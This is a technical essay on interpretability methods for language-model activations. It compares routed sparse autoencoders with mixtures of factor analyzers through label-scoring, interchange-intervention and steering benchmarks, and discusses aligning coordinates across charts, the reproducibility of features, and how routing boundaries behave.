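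An MFA needs labels for only two parts, while an SAE may need dozens. This helps a reader who wants a short explanation, but it follows from the model's design, and a K-means model would need a label for only one part. The fraction also excludes the part of the activation that the model fails to reconstruct, so it should appear next to the reconstruction error.

### Automated scores for routed features

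The detection method that Juang and colleagues published in 2024 is a stricter test. One language model writes a description of a feature from the passages that activate it most. A judge that has not seen those passages then uses only the description to predict which new passages activate the feature. The new passages include some that activate the feature weakly and random ones that do not activate it.

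Mudide and colleagues tested whether a judge could use a feature's label to predict which passages activate it, using 1,000 random features from Switch SAEs and TopK SAEs. With equal compute, the two kinds were about equally interpretable. With equal width, the judge recognised more of the passages that activated Switch SAE features, but also more often predicted activity where there was none. They suspect this is because Switch SAEs contain duplicates of common features, which are easy to detect and prone to false positives.

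Routing could cause such errors even when a description is accurate within one expert. Suppose two experts each have a feature for commas. Each feature is active only on commas that the router sends to its expert, so a judge who reads "commas" will wrongly expect the first feature to be active on the second expert's commas. The description would also need to include the routing condition, which is often the hardest part to put into words.

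False positives matter more than they seem to, because most features are rare. If a feature is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones, the feature will be active in fewer than 1% of the passages the judge labels active.

*Beyond Redundancy* reports that Scale SAE features scored higher than those of Switch, TopK and Gated SAEs at every level of activation when Llama-3 judged them. The TopK and Gated SAEs were the same narrow ones used in the reconstruction tests, so each of their features probably had to cover more. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether routing itself makes features easier to describe.

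Shafran and colleagues did not report a detection score for their charts, although the method would apply to charts without changes. The judge would read a chart's description and predict which new passages the mixture assigns to that chart. Passages from neighbouring charts would be the hardest negatives, since a description such as "films" may fit several charts equally well.

### Testing a label by swapping activations

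A description can predict where a chart is active even if the language model doesn't use what the chart represents. Interventions directly test whether it does. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses interchange interventions, which copy one variable from one run of the language model into another.

Suppose the model has to add 17 and 25, and a researcher believes that certain features record whether to carry a one. The researcher runs the model on a second sum, 30 + 47, which needs no carry, and records those features. They then run the model on 17 + 25 again and replace the features with the recorded values. If the features really hold the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. For features that span a linear subspace with projection matrix P, the intervention is

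$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + P\,(x_{\text{other}} - x_{\text{base}})$$

The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the predicted answer. Shafran and colleagues used two of the benchmark's tasks:

- **RAVEL** tests whether a method can separate a city's continent, country and language. Replacing Paris's continent with that of an Asian city should change the answer about its continent but not the answer about its language.
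- **The multiple-choice task** tests for a pointer to the position of the correct answer. Suppose the base question has its correct answer fourth, in a list lettered A to D, and the other question has its correct answer second, in a list lettered P to S. Copying the pointer should make the model answer B. If it answers Q, the intervention has copied the letter instead.

All the methods need some supervision. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) uses examples of the desired answers to learn which coordinates to swap. Used alone, it selects individual entries of the activation. The benchmark also applies it to principal components and SAE features, and Shafran and colleagues apply it to the chart identity and local coordinates of an MFA. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the examples to learn the directions themselves, which span a low-dimensional subspace, on the assumption that a concept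 may be spread across many neurons (*Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, 2026).

The table gives Shafran and colleagues' reported results for the best layer. The first column of scores is for a baseline that swaps the entire activation and comes from Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. That paper's scores for the other baselines differ from those shown here by up to about three points.

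| Language model | Variable | Whole activation | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 62 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56 | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 57 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | Answer position | 77 | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 62 | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
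| | Language | 57 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 53 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | Answer position | 68 | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beats the SAE on all eight variables and beats DBM on five. It also scores slightly higher than DAS on continents. Beating the SAE is a modest achievement on this benchmark, because Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features did no better than the raw entries of the activation. On languages and countries, the SAE often scores within a few points of swapping the entire activation.

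In the multiple-choice results, MFA scores only two or three points above the whole-activation baseline, and for Llama it scores below PCA. The validation set has 50 questions, so a score of 80 has a standard error of nearly 6 points if each question counts once. Shafran and colleagues also chose the best of four combinations of rank and number of charts for each task, apparently on the same questions, which tends to raise MFA's score slightly.

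The choice of layer matters more than the choice of method here. PCA, SAE, MFA and DBM all peak at layer 17 of Gemma, with scores between 65 and 82. One layer earlier, they score between 36 and 54.

MFA's continent scores, by contrast, stay close to their maximum up to the last layer, where MFA scores 85.4 in Gemma and DBM only 61.8. By that point the model is about to produce its answer, so the charts may be separating the possible answers instead of an attribute of the city. Testing the same swap at the city's own token, in an earlier layer, would help distinguish these two explanations.

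DAS is no longer the strongest method. Arad and colleagues report two extensions with non-linear functions that reach about 89 for continents and 79 for both countries and languages on Llama, 7 to 16 points above MFA. They warn that such flexible methods can learn a variable that the language model doesn't contain. MFA is less exposed to this risk because it learns its charts without using the desired answers, and only the mask depends on them.

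These results come from small mixtures fitted to the benchmark's own data, so they don't validate the labels from the large mixtures. The multiple-choice task has only 110 training questions, so a mixture of 100 or 250 charts has about one question per chart or fewer, though each question can supply several activations. To test a label such as "film genres", a researcher has to run the swap on the chart with that label, using passages written for the purpose.

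### Does localization need charts?

Shafran and colleagues ran two ablations that together show which part of the mixture does the work. In one, they allowed DBM to select only centroids. In the other, they replaced the mixture with a single factor analyzer of the same rank, which has directions but no separate regions. For Gemma-2-2B, the scores were:

| Model | Continent | Language | Country | Answer position |
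|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MFA | 86 | 64 | 60 | 80 |
| Centroids only | 86 | 64 | 59 | 39 |
| One factor analyzer | same as MFA | same as MFA | same as MFA | 35 |

On RAVEL, interventions work when they swap only the centroids or only the coordinates. Shafran and colleagues take the first ablation to mean that the variables are mainly regional information. But a single analyzer, which has only one region, does just as well. Both results make sense if the cities' attributes differ along a few shared directions. Clusters would then form along those directions, so swapping centroids would work. A global model could find the same directions, so swapping coordinates would work too. The RAVEL results are therefore not evidence that the activations need charts.

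The multiple-choice task looks like better evidence. Centroids alone are not enough there. A single analyzer scores 35.0 on Gemma and 34.8 on Llama, while the mixtures score 80.2 and 70.5. Shafran and colleagues conclude that more complex settings need locality.

However, the single analyzer has at most 50 directions, while a mixture with 250 charts of rank 50 has 12,500. Testing a single analyzer with a much higher rank would show whether the extra regions or just the extra directions make the difference. PCA is also global, and with all its components available to the mask it scores 77.9 on Gemma and 74.3 on Llama. DAS reaches 92 with one linear subspace that applies to every question, so the answer's position has a good global description, but the main directions of variation don't include it. Charts help an unsupervised method find the variable, which is useful when no labelled examples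 exist.

### Steering towards a centroid

Swapping activations tests whether a chart contains a known variable. Steering tests a chart's own label, by pushing activations towards the chart and checking whether the text changes to match. An SAE feature is a direction, so the usual method adds a multiple of it. A centroid is a position, so Shafran and colleagues move the activation part of the way there:

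$$x' = x + \alpha f \quad \text{(feature)}, \qquad x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k \quad \text{(centroid)}$$

For x = (3, 1), a centroid at (5, 0) and α = 0.5, the second formula gives (4, 0.5), halfway between x and the centroid. Adding half the centroid to x instead would give (5.5, 1), which is past the centroid in the first coordinate. In a pilot on 100 charts in layer 18 of Gemma, moving towards the centroid scored 0.24 on average and adding it scored 0.124. SAE features did slightly better with addition, at 0.195 compared with 0.177. Shafran and colleagues describe the SAE difference as a sharp drop, but it is small for 100 features with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

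The main experiment follows the procedure of Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering:

1. Choose 250 random charts or features and start each text with "I think that".
2. Try about 15 steering strengths, and generate eight continuations at each.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini score each continuation from 0 to 2 for its match with the label (the concept score) and from 0 to 2 for fluency.
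4. Combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, and keep the best strength for each chart or feature.

The harmonic mean of the concept score c and the fluency score f is 2cf/(c + f), which is high only when both scores are high. A text with a concept score of 0.2 and a fluency score of 1 gets only 0.33.

On Gemma-2-2B, the centroids' median score was roughly twice that of the SAE features. On Llama-3.1-8B it was about a third higher, and weak results at layer 8 pulled the average down. Layer 8 also had the implausible reconstruction errors, and poorly scaled starting values could be one reason for the weak steering there. Adding charts did not consistently improve the results in either model.

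The gain comes from the concept score. Fluency was lower than with SAEs in every layer and at every mixture size, by 10% to 16% on Gemma and by up to 7% on Llama. Moving towards a centroid also removes part of the original activation, which may explain some of the lower fluency.

Two supervised approaches did better than both centroids and SAE features: ReFT-r1, which learns a direction for each concept from labelled examples, and prompting, which here means starting the text with a sentence that names the concept. Wu and colleagues had already found that simple baselines steer better than SAEs, and *The Eiffel Tower Llama* also reports that steering Llama with SAE features worked less well than a direct instruction. Centroids narrow this gap, but prompting is still the better way to get text about a given topic.

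The comparison has a weakness as a test of labels, because each method steers towards its own set of concepts. The SAE features use Neuronpedia's descriptions, while the charts use descriptions from their own labelling procedure. A more accurate description raises the concept score even if the steering vector is no better. Some concepts are also easier to produce than others. Many of Gemma's charts centre on a single word, and a judge can easily see whether that word appears. This might explain why the gain was larger on Gemma. To separate these effects, a researcher could choose concepts that have both a chart and an SAE feature, write one description for each concept, and score both methods against it.

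The steering scores also don't test the local directions, since the intervention uses only the centroid. K-means centroids might do equally well, but Shafran and colleagues did not include them in this experiment. A researcher can test a local label, such as "sports leagues" in the "National" chart, by moving an activation to the centroid and then shifting it towards the local coordinates of the sports examples. The natural control is a shift of the same length in a random direction within the chart. If both shifts make the model write about sport equally often, the label describes the region rather than the direction.

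## Matching features between charts

Labels and interventions test one chart at a time, but many questions concern all of a language model's activations. Coordinate 3 in one chart has no relation to coordinate 3 in another, and in a mixture of factor analyzers it isn't fixed within a single chart either. Answering these questions with an atlas therefore requires matching coordinates between charts first.

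### Coordinates without fixed axes

Suppose a chart has the loadings w₁ = (2, 0, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1, 0). Turning the axes by 45 degrees replaces them with (w₁ − w₂)/√2 = (1.41, −0.71, 0) and (w₁ + w₂)/√2 = (1.41, 0.71, 0). Both versions give the first entry a variance of 4, the second a variance of 1, and no covariance between them, because for any rotation Q

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = W Q Q^\top W^\top = W W^\top$$

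Rotating a chart's loadings W by 45 degrees within their subspace doesn't change the likelihood, which depends on W only through WWᵀ. But the rotation can change an activation's local coordinates from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). If the first coordinate measured one concept before the rotation, both coordinates contain some of it afterward. Training may end with either set of loadings.

A researcher can fix each chart's axes by convention, for example by rotating the loadings until WᵀΨ⁻¹W is diagonal and sorting the directions by strength, much as PCA sorts its directions by variance. This determines the axes up to their signs, as long as no two strengths are nearly equal. The axes still don't correspond across charts, since the third-strongest direction might be formality in a chart of legal text and quantity in a chart of recipes.

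Without matched coordinates, several common analyses become harder:

- **Counting.** With 8,000 charts, the researcher needs a direction and a threshold for each, instead of a single feature.
- **Probing.** A linear classifier on the local coordinates of 8,000 charts of rank 10 needs 88,000 weights, because every chart has its own constant and ten slopes. A training set of 100,000 labelled activations contains only about 12 per chart. Training the classifier on x directly avoids the problem but makes no use of the atlas.
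- **Steering.** A direction tested in one chart may have a different effect in another.
- **Circuit tracing.** This means following how features in one layer affect features in later layers. With an atlas at every layer, one mechanism can appear as many separate chains, one for each sequence of charts that tokens pass through. Mudide and colleagues warn that duplicated features could complicate both steering and circuit discovery in Switch SAEs, but did not test this.

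All loadings are vectors in the same activation space, so a researcher can skip alignment by taking a direction w from one chart and computing w · x for every activation. This works if the concept has the same direction in every chart, but in that case a global dictionary could have stored the direction once. Alignment is meant for concepts whose direction changes from chart to chart.

### How much experts and charts repeat each other

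Mudide and colleagues looked for duplicates by finding each feature's nearest neighbour, the other feature whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own. In TopK SAEs, no feature had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.9. In Switch SAEs of the same width, 5% to 10% of features did, and the share was lower at higher L0.

They conclude that duplicates reduce the dictionary's capacity by up to 10%. The loss depends on how many copies each feature has. If duplicates come in pairs, half of them are redundant, but if all 16 experts have a copy, 15 of the 16 are. In a Switch SAE with 16 experts and 24,576 features, 5% to 10% of the dictionary would be 77 to 154 distinct features, each learned separately by every expert.

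Mudide and colleagues compared whole experts by averaging the similarity between each feature in one expert and its nearest neighbour in another. Two random blocks of the same size from a TopK SAE score about 0.2. Every pair among the 16 experts scored higher. Experts 7 and 10 were very similar, while expert 0 had little in common with most others. In a two-dimensional map of another Switch SAE, encoder vectors clustered by expert, but decoder vectors did so much less. Two experts may therefore write the same direction but detect it differently, and comparing only their decoders would miss this difference.

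A threshold of 0.9 also misses rotated copies. If two experts each describe the same plane with two perpendicular features, and one pair is rotated 45 degrees from the other, the highest similarity between the pairs is 0.71. The duplicate count would be zero even though both experts had learned the same plane.

*Beyond Redundancy* uses the same threshold, and its abstract reports that the Scale SAE cuts redundancy by 99% compared with earlier routed SAEs. If 10% of 24,576 features had duplicates before, about 25 features would have them afterwards. In its experiments section, the paper attributes a large drop to opening at least two experts, and a further reduction of over 50% to feature scaling at an L0 of 16. That section doesn't specify whether the similarities are between encoder or decoder vectors. This matters because feature scaling pushes the encoder vectors apart by construction,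 so a lower similarity between them would be weaker evidence that the features had become more distinct.

A second measurement in *Beyond Redundancy* is more relevant to comparing tokens. It calculates the average share of active features that two verbs have in common, using a set of 13,500 verbs. If each token uses only one of 64 experts and routing is even, 98% of pairs go to different experts and cannot share any features. With one expert per token, most pairs did share none, and similar tokens often activated entirely different copies of the same features. A researcher comparing two past-tense verbs might therefore find no common feature, even though each expert has one for the past tense. With several experts per token, more pairs shared features, especially when L0 was above 16.

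For MFAs, the available evidence concerns themes instead of directions. Of the 670 charts that Shafran and colleagues took from their mixtures of 8,000, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, 36% with at least two, and 20% with all three. On average, a chart shared a theme with 1.17 of its three neighbours, or 39%. Running the same test on randomly paired charts would show how much of this comes from a lenient judge. A shared theme also doesn't imply shared coordinates. One neighbourhood contained charts for happiness and surprise, both emotions, but their loadings could still measure different things. The neighbourhoods are still useful for deciding which charts to align. Eight thousand charts form 32 million pairs, but linking each chart to its three nearest neighbours leaves at most 24,000.

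### Aligning two charts

Before aligning two charts, it helps to check whether they vary in similar directions. Let B₁ and B₂ be matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two local subspaces. The singular values of B₂ᵀB₁ are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. A cosine of 1 means the charts share a direction, and a cosine of 0 means some direction in one chart is perpendicular to every direction in the other. The average of the squared cosines is the overlap used earlier to compare two halves of the data. For random subspaces of rank 10 in Gemma-2-2B, the largest cosine is about 0.13, so values of 0.5 or more are far above chance.

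If the subspaces overlap, Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection that best converts one chart's coordinates into the other's. It needs activations near the boundary that both charts describe well. In this example, both charts lie in the same plane:

- Chart 1 has its centroid at (0, 0) and the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1).
- Chart 2 has its centroid at (4, 0) and the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

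| Activation | Coordinates in chart 1 | Coordinates in chart 2 | Chart 1, minus mean | Chart 2, minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (−0.4, 2.2) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (−2.0, 1.0) | (0, −1) | (−0.8, −0.6) |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1.8, 2.4) | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The alignment takes three steps:

1. Subtract each chart's mean coordinates, which are (2, 0) and (−1.2, 1.6), as in the last two columns.
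2. For each activation, multiply its centred chart 2 coordinates, written as a column, by its centred chart 1 coordinates, written as a row. Adding the four results gives a matrix M.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ and set Q = UVᵀ.

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1.6 \\ -1.6 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying coordinates in chart 1 by Q and adding the offset (−2.4, 3.2) converts them to chart 2. A step of 1 along the first coordinate of chart 1 becomes the step (0.6, −0.8) in chart 2. If that first coordinate measures negation, then an activation with coordinates (a, b) in chart 2 has a negation score of 0.6a − 0.8b + 4. The first activation scores 0.6 × (−0.4) − 0.8 × 2.2 + 4 = 2, the same as in chart 1. The researcher can therefore use the same threshold for negation in both charts.

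The fit is perfect only because the charts share a plane. Procrustes alignment always returns a valid rotation or reflection, even for charts with nothing in common, because it discards the singular values in Σ. The researcher should therefore measure how well the converted coordinates predict the real ones on held-out activations and treat directions without a close counterpart as missing from the other chart.

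An MFA needs an extra step because its loadings have different lengths and its coordinates shrink towards zero. The researcher should first express each local offset W_kẑ_k in a basis of perpendicular unit vectors.

### One coordinate system for many charts

Aligning charts in pairs can give inconsistent results, so other methods look for one set of global coordinates. Roweis, Saul and Hinton (2001), in *Global Coordination of Local Linear Models*, do this while training an MFA. Each chart has an affine map from its local coordinates to the global ones, and training penalizes charts that share responsibility for an activation but place it at different global positions. Rotating the loadings doesn't change the likelihood, so training can choose rotations that agree without worsening the fit.

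Brand (2002), in *Charting a Manifold*, instead fits the charts first, with a prior that favours similar subspaces in neighbouring charts. The second stage finds all the affine maps together. If g_k(x) is the global position that chart k assigns to x, the maps minimize

$$\sum_{x} \sum_{k<l} r_k(x)\,r_l(x)\,\lVert g_k(x) - g_l(x) \rVert^2$$

under a constraint that stops all positions from collapsing to one point.

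Both methods depend on activations for which two charts share responsibility, and such activations are rare in high dimensions. If the responsibilities are 0.9999 and 0.0001, their product is about 0.0001, so the activation has almost no influence on the maps. Softer responsibilities would help, and so would giving equal weight to the two charts nearest each activation.

Local tangent space alignment, by Zhang and Zha, needs no probability model:

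1. Take the nearest neighbours of each activation x_i, subtract their mean and run PCA. The neighbours' R local coordinates become the columns of a matrix Θ_i.
2. Let T_i hold the unknown global coordinates of the same neighbours, also with their mean subtracted. Look for a matrix L_i that makes L_iΘ_i as close as possible to T_i. Least squares gives L_i = T_iΘ_i⁺, where Θ_i⁺ is the pseudoinverse.
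3. Substitute this L_i into the error. What remains depends only on the global coordinates:

$$\sum_i \lVert T_i - L_i\Theta_i \rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \lVert T_i\,(I - \Theta_i^{+}\Theta_i) \rVert_F^2$$

4. Write this sum as the trace of TBTᵀ, where T contains the global coordinates of all activations and B is a fixed matrix computed from the Θ_i. Minimize it while requiring TTᵀ = I, which rules out the solution where every coordinate is zero. The answer consists of the eigenvectors of B with the smallest eigenvalues, leaving out the constant vector, which would give every activation the same coordinate.

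The method finds the best solution directly, without a risk of local minima. But B has a row for every activation, so in practice the researcher would run the method on a sample. The method also needs overlapping neighbourhoods. If each activation belongs to only one K-means cluster, the clusters share no activations that could be used to align their coordinates. The maps L_i can also stretch distances, so a difference of 1 in a global coordinate may represent a larger change in the activations in one region than in another.

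All three methods compute global coordinates of one fixed dimension. If recipes vary in ten ways and contracts in ten unrelated ways, each of ten global coordinates would have to represent one kind of variation in recipes and an unrelated kind in contracts. It is safer to align only groups of neighbouring charts with small principal angles between them.

Even charts that match their neighbours perfectly may not fit into one system. Suppose seven charts cover the days of the week, and one coordinate rises by 1 from each day to the next. If Monday is 1, then Sunday is 7, and the next step makes Monday 8. Placing the days on a circle removes this conflict, but it requires two global coordinates.

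### Transport around a loop

Rotations can fail in the same way. Let Q₂₁ convert coordinates from chart 1 to chart 2, Q₃₂ from chart 2 to chart 3, and Q₁₃ from chart 3 back to chart 1. The product

$$h = Q_{13}\,Q_{32}\,Q_{21}$$

shows what happens to a direction when these maps carry it around the loop. Carrying a direction from chart to chart is called transport, and the change after a full loop is its holonomy. If each map turns the coordinates by 30 degrees in the same sense, the loop turns them by 90 degrees, and a direction that started along coordinate 1 returns along coordinate 2.

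Choosing different axes within the charts cannot fix this. Rotating the axes of chart 1 by U turns h into UhUᵀ, and changes to the other charts' axes cancel out, so the distance between h and the identity matrix stays the same. Rotations can align the charts consistently only if h is the identity for every loop. If it is, the researcher can construct the alignment by choosing axes in one chart and carrying them along a tree of links that reaches every other chart once.

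Javidnia measured two kinds of mismatch in local PCA atlases of three language models. For each link between charts, ridge regression on their shared activations gives a linear map from one chart's coordinates to the other's, and Q is the orthogonal matrix closest to it. A second matrix, P, is the orthogonal matrix closest to B₂ᵀB₁, so it depends only on the directions of the two charts. The shearing score measures the difference between these two conversions:

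$$D_{\text{shear}} = \frac{\lVert Q - P \rVert_F}{2\sqrt{R}}$$

In the worked example P equals Q, so the score is 0. It would be 1 if Q were −P, and is about 0.71 for two random orthogonal matrices. To score holonomy, Javidnia multiplies the products PᵀQ along a loop to get h, then divides the distance between h and the identity by √(2R). Javidnia gives the range of this holonomy score as 0 to 1, but it can reach √2, and a random orthogonal matrix scores about 1.

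| Language model | Largest connected group, out of 128 charts | Independent loops | Median shearing | Mean holonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90 | 84 | 0.208 | 0.554 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 78 | 61 | 0.239 | 0.690 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 106 | 80 | 0.173 | 0.546 |

The two conversions agree far better than they would by chance, but not well enough to use them interchangeably. If P and Q differed by the same angle in every direction, Llama's median shearing score would correspond to 24 degrees and its mean holonomy to 46 degrees.

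However, the holonomy figures come from multiplying matrices that use different coordinate systems. PᵀQ carries a vector from chart 1 to chart 2 and back, so its entries refer to the axes of chart 1, while the next product in the loop refers to the axes of chart 2. The result therefore depends on arbitrary choices, such as the signs of the PCA directions. With two directions per chart, flipping one axis can turn a mismatch of +20 degrees into −20 degrees, so a loop with two such mismatches could add up to 40 degrees or to zero. The published proof that the score doesn't depend on the axes wrongly assumes that PᵀQ changes with them in the same way as Q does. Multiplying the maps Q, as in the formula for h above, avoids the problem. Until someone recalculates the scores that way, they are weak evidence that transport in these models depends on the path.

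Sampling error can also look like holonomy. Javidnia found that removing unreliable links lowered Llama's mean score from 0.554 to 0.456, but left only 17 of the 84 loops. To estimate the error for one link, a researcher can split the shared activations into two halves and fit a map to each. Applying the first map and then the inverse of the second should return every direction unchanged, so any difference is noise.

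None of these scores measure whether a concept keeps its meaning from one chart to the next, but a researcher can test this by steering. If a direction produces negation in chart 1, they can convert it to chart 2 and add it to activations there. The converted direction should produce negation better than both a random direction of the same length and the original, unconverted direction.

### Global dictionaries also change between runs

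This problem may not be specific to local models, since SAEs also learn different features each time someone trains them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors led to the same match and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

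Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Wider dictionaries and a larger number of active features lowered the share, while longer training raised it. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865.

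Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match. Many features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features mattered much less for reconstruction, and removing four times as many of them did less damage than removing stable ones. They were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features.

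Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the instability to rotation, as in a factor analyzer. The unstable features of different runs span similar subspaces, but each run chooses different directions within them. These subspaces are large, with an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions the features use) of about 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap by the same percentage on the measure used earlier to compare charts, so only an overlap well above that level is evidence of a common structure.

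The amount of training data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature.

| Training activations | Shared features, BatchTopK SAE | Shared features, ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
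| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

By 25 million activations, loss recovered was already very close to the reference, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are reproducible. These percentages may be too high for runs with different seeds. In two of the three examples that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching features have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs began from the same weights.

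These studies undermine the idea that an SAE finds the one true list of a model's features. But they measure whether separate runs find the same features, and an atlas raises the separate problem of comparing features within one trained model. Even if another run never finds feature 512, a researcher can still compare that feature's scores on a contract and a poem. With an atlas, the researcher must first align the charts' features to make that comparison.

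An SAE's counts aren't fully reliable either, even with a shared direction. As Paulo and Belrose note, a feature for words starting with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a more specific feature for "lion" activates instead. A researcher using the first feature to count words that start with L would then miss "lion". But the researcher can look for such gaps in one list of features, whereas an atlas could have them in every chart.

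The property that matters depends on the claim. Comparing how often negation occurs in two collections of text requires comparability within one model. Claiming that the language model has a distinct representation of negation requires reproducibility, regardless of the method used to find that representation.

Shafran and colleagues trained one mixture for each combination of layer and size, so their results can't show how reproducible the charts are. To test this, a researcher can fit two mixtures with different seeds, assign the same held-out activations to charts in both, and use the Hungarian algorithm to pair the charts so that they share as many activations as possible. If two paired charts contain 1,000 and 1,200 activations and have 800 in common, they share 800 of 1,400 distinct activations, or 57%. The principal angles between the paired charts then show whether their local directions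 also recur. Individual loadings can rotate freely, so they aren't suitable for this comparison. If a chart has no good match, several charts in the other run may together cover the same activations, in which case the region is reproducible even though its division into charts isn't.

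## Testing what a routing decision means

Alignment makes coordinates comparable between charts, but it doesn't explain why an activation belongs to one chart instead of another. If expert i receives a fraction f_i of the activations, that choice carries on average

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \log_2 f_i$$

bits, which is at most log₂ N for N experts. For 16 equally used experts, that is 4 bits. Specifying 32 active features out of an expert's 1,536 takes about 220 more, but a reader can't interpret any of those without the first 4.

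Suppose that feature 12 of expert 3 responds to negation. Expert 3 opens for one activation in 16, and the feature is active on a tenth of those, or 0.6% of all activations. On another 5.6%, the feature is off because the SAE computes its score but keeps other features, which is some evidence against negation. The feature is also off on the remaining 93.75%, but there expert 3 stays closed, so the SAE never computes the score and nothing checks for negation.

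A dataset of feature scores should mark the features of closed experts as missing. If it records zero both for these features and for inactive features of open experts, a classifier trained on the scores will partly learn which experts the router chose. A researcher can fill in the missing scores by forcing an expert to encode every activation, but training did not prepare it for activations that usually go to other experts.

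An MFA's formula gives an activation local coordinates in every chart, even charts with almost no responsibility for it. The coordinates in those charts are extrapolations and carry little information about the activation.

### Flat and curved boundaries

The three common routers divide activation space differently. In the table, w_i is the router's vector for expert i and b_r is its offset.

| Router | Chart or expert i beats j when | Boundary |
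|---|---|---|
| Softmax router | $(w_i - w_j)\cdot(x - b_r) > 0$ | flat |
| K-means | $\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert^2 < \lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$ | flat, halfway between the centroids |
| MFA | $\pi_i\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_i, C_i) > \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)$ | usually curved |

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so each input goes to the expert with the highest score, and the boundary between two experts is linear. In the router of Mudide and colleagues, all these boundaries pass through b_r, and the regions are cones that meet there. The single direction w_i − w_j determines which of experts i and j scores higher. Adding the same vector to every w_i doesn't change any routing decision, so the individual vectors matter less than their differences.

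K-means boundaries are flat because the squared length of x appears on both sides and cancels.

In an MFA, the log-odds between charts i and j include a quadratic term, xᵀ(C_i⁻¹ − C_j⁻¹)x, which disappears only if the two charts have the same covariance. Suppose two equally weighted charts on a line have the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 3. The narrow chart is more probable between −1.57 and 1.57, and the wide chart is more probable on both sides, so its region is in two pieces. With shared noise and ten loadings per chart, the quadratic term can involve up to 20 directions. Explaining why an activation belongs to one chart and not its neighbour can therefore take much more than a single contrast.

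### A small step that changes the whole code

The two charts in the Procrustes example cover the same plane, and a nearest-centroid router separates them where the first entry of x is 2. A step of 0.02 across that line has the following effect:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (1.99, 1.00) | (2.01, 1.00) |
| Chart | 1 | 2 |
| Local coordinates | (1.99, 1.00) | (−0.39, 2.19) |
| Reconstruction | (1.99, 1.00) | (2.01, 1.00) |

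The activation moved by less than 1% of its length, yet its chart and both coordinates changed. The coordinates differ almost entirely because the chart changed, since the map between the charts converts the old coordinates to (−0.41, 2.21), which is 0.02 from the new ones.

A Switch SAE has no such map. When an activation crosses a boundary, all 32 active features switch off and 32 features from another expert replace them. A global TopK SAE also changes abruptly, but it usually swaps one feature for another. At the boundary, those two features have equal scores, and the other 31 active features score higher.

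The distance to the nearest boundary shows how fragile a route is. For a softmax router that has chosen expert i, it is

$$\min_{j \neq i}\; \frac{(w_i - w_j)\cdot(x - b_r)}{\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert}$$

A Switch SAE may also reconstruct activations less accurately near a boundary. It multiplies the chosen expert's output by that expert's probability, which cannot be much above 0.5 near a boundary because the two best experts have nearly equal probabilities. Plotting reconstruction error against distance to the boundary would show whether training compensates for this.

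### Learned routers and native routers

The router of a Switch SAE and the responsibilities of an MFA only describe a language model's activations, so deleting them would leave the model's output unchanged. A mixture-of-experts model uses its native router to compute its output, so changing a native route changes the computation. Switch SAE routes and MFA responsibilities may still correspond to something the language model uses, but showing that takes separate evidence.

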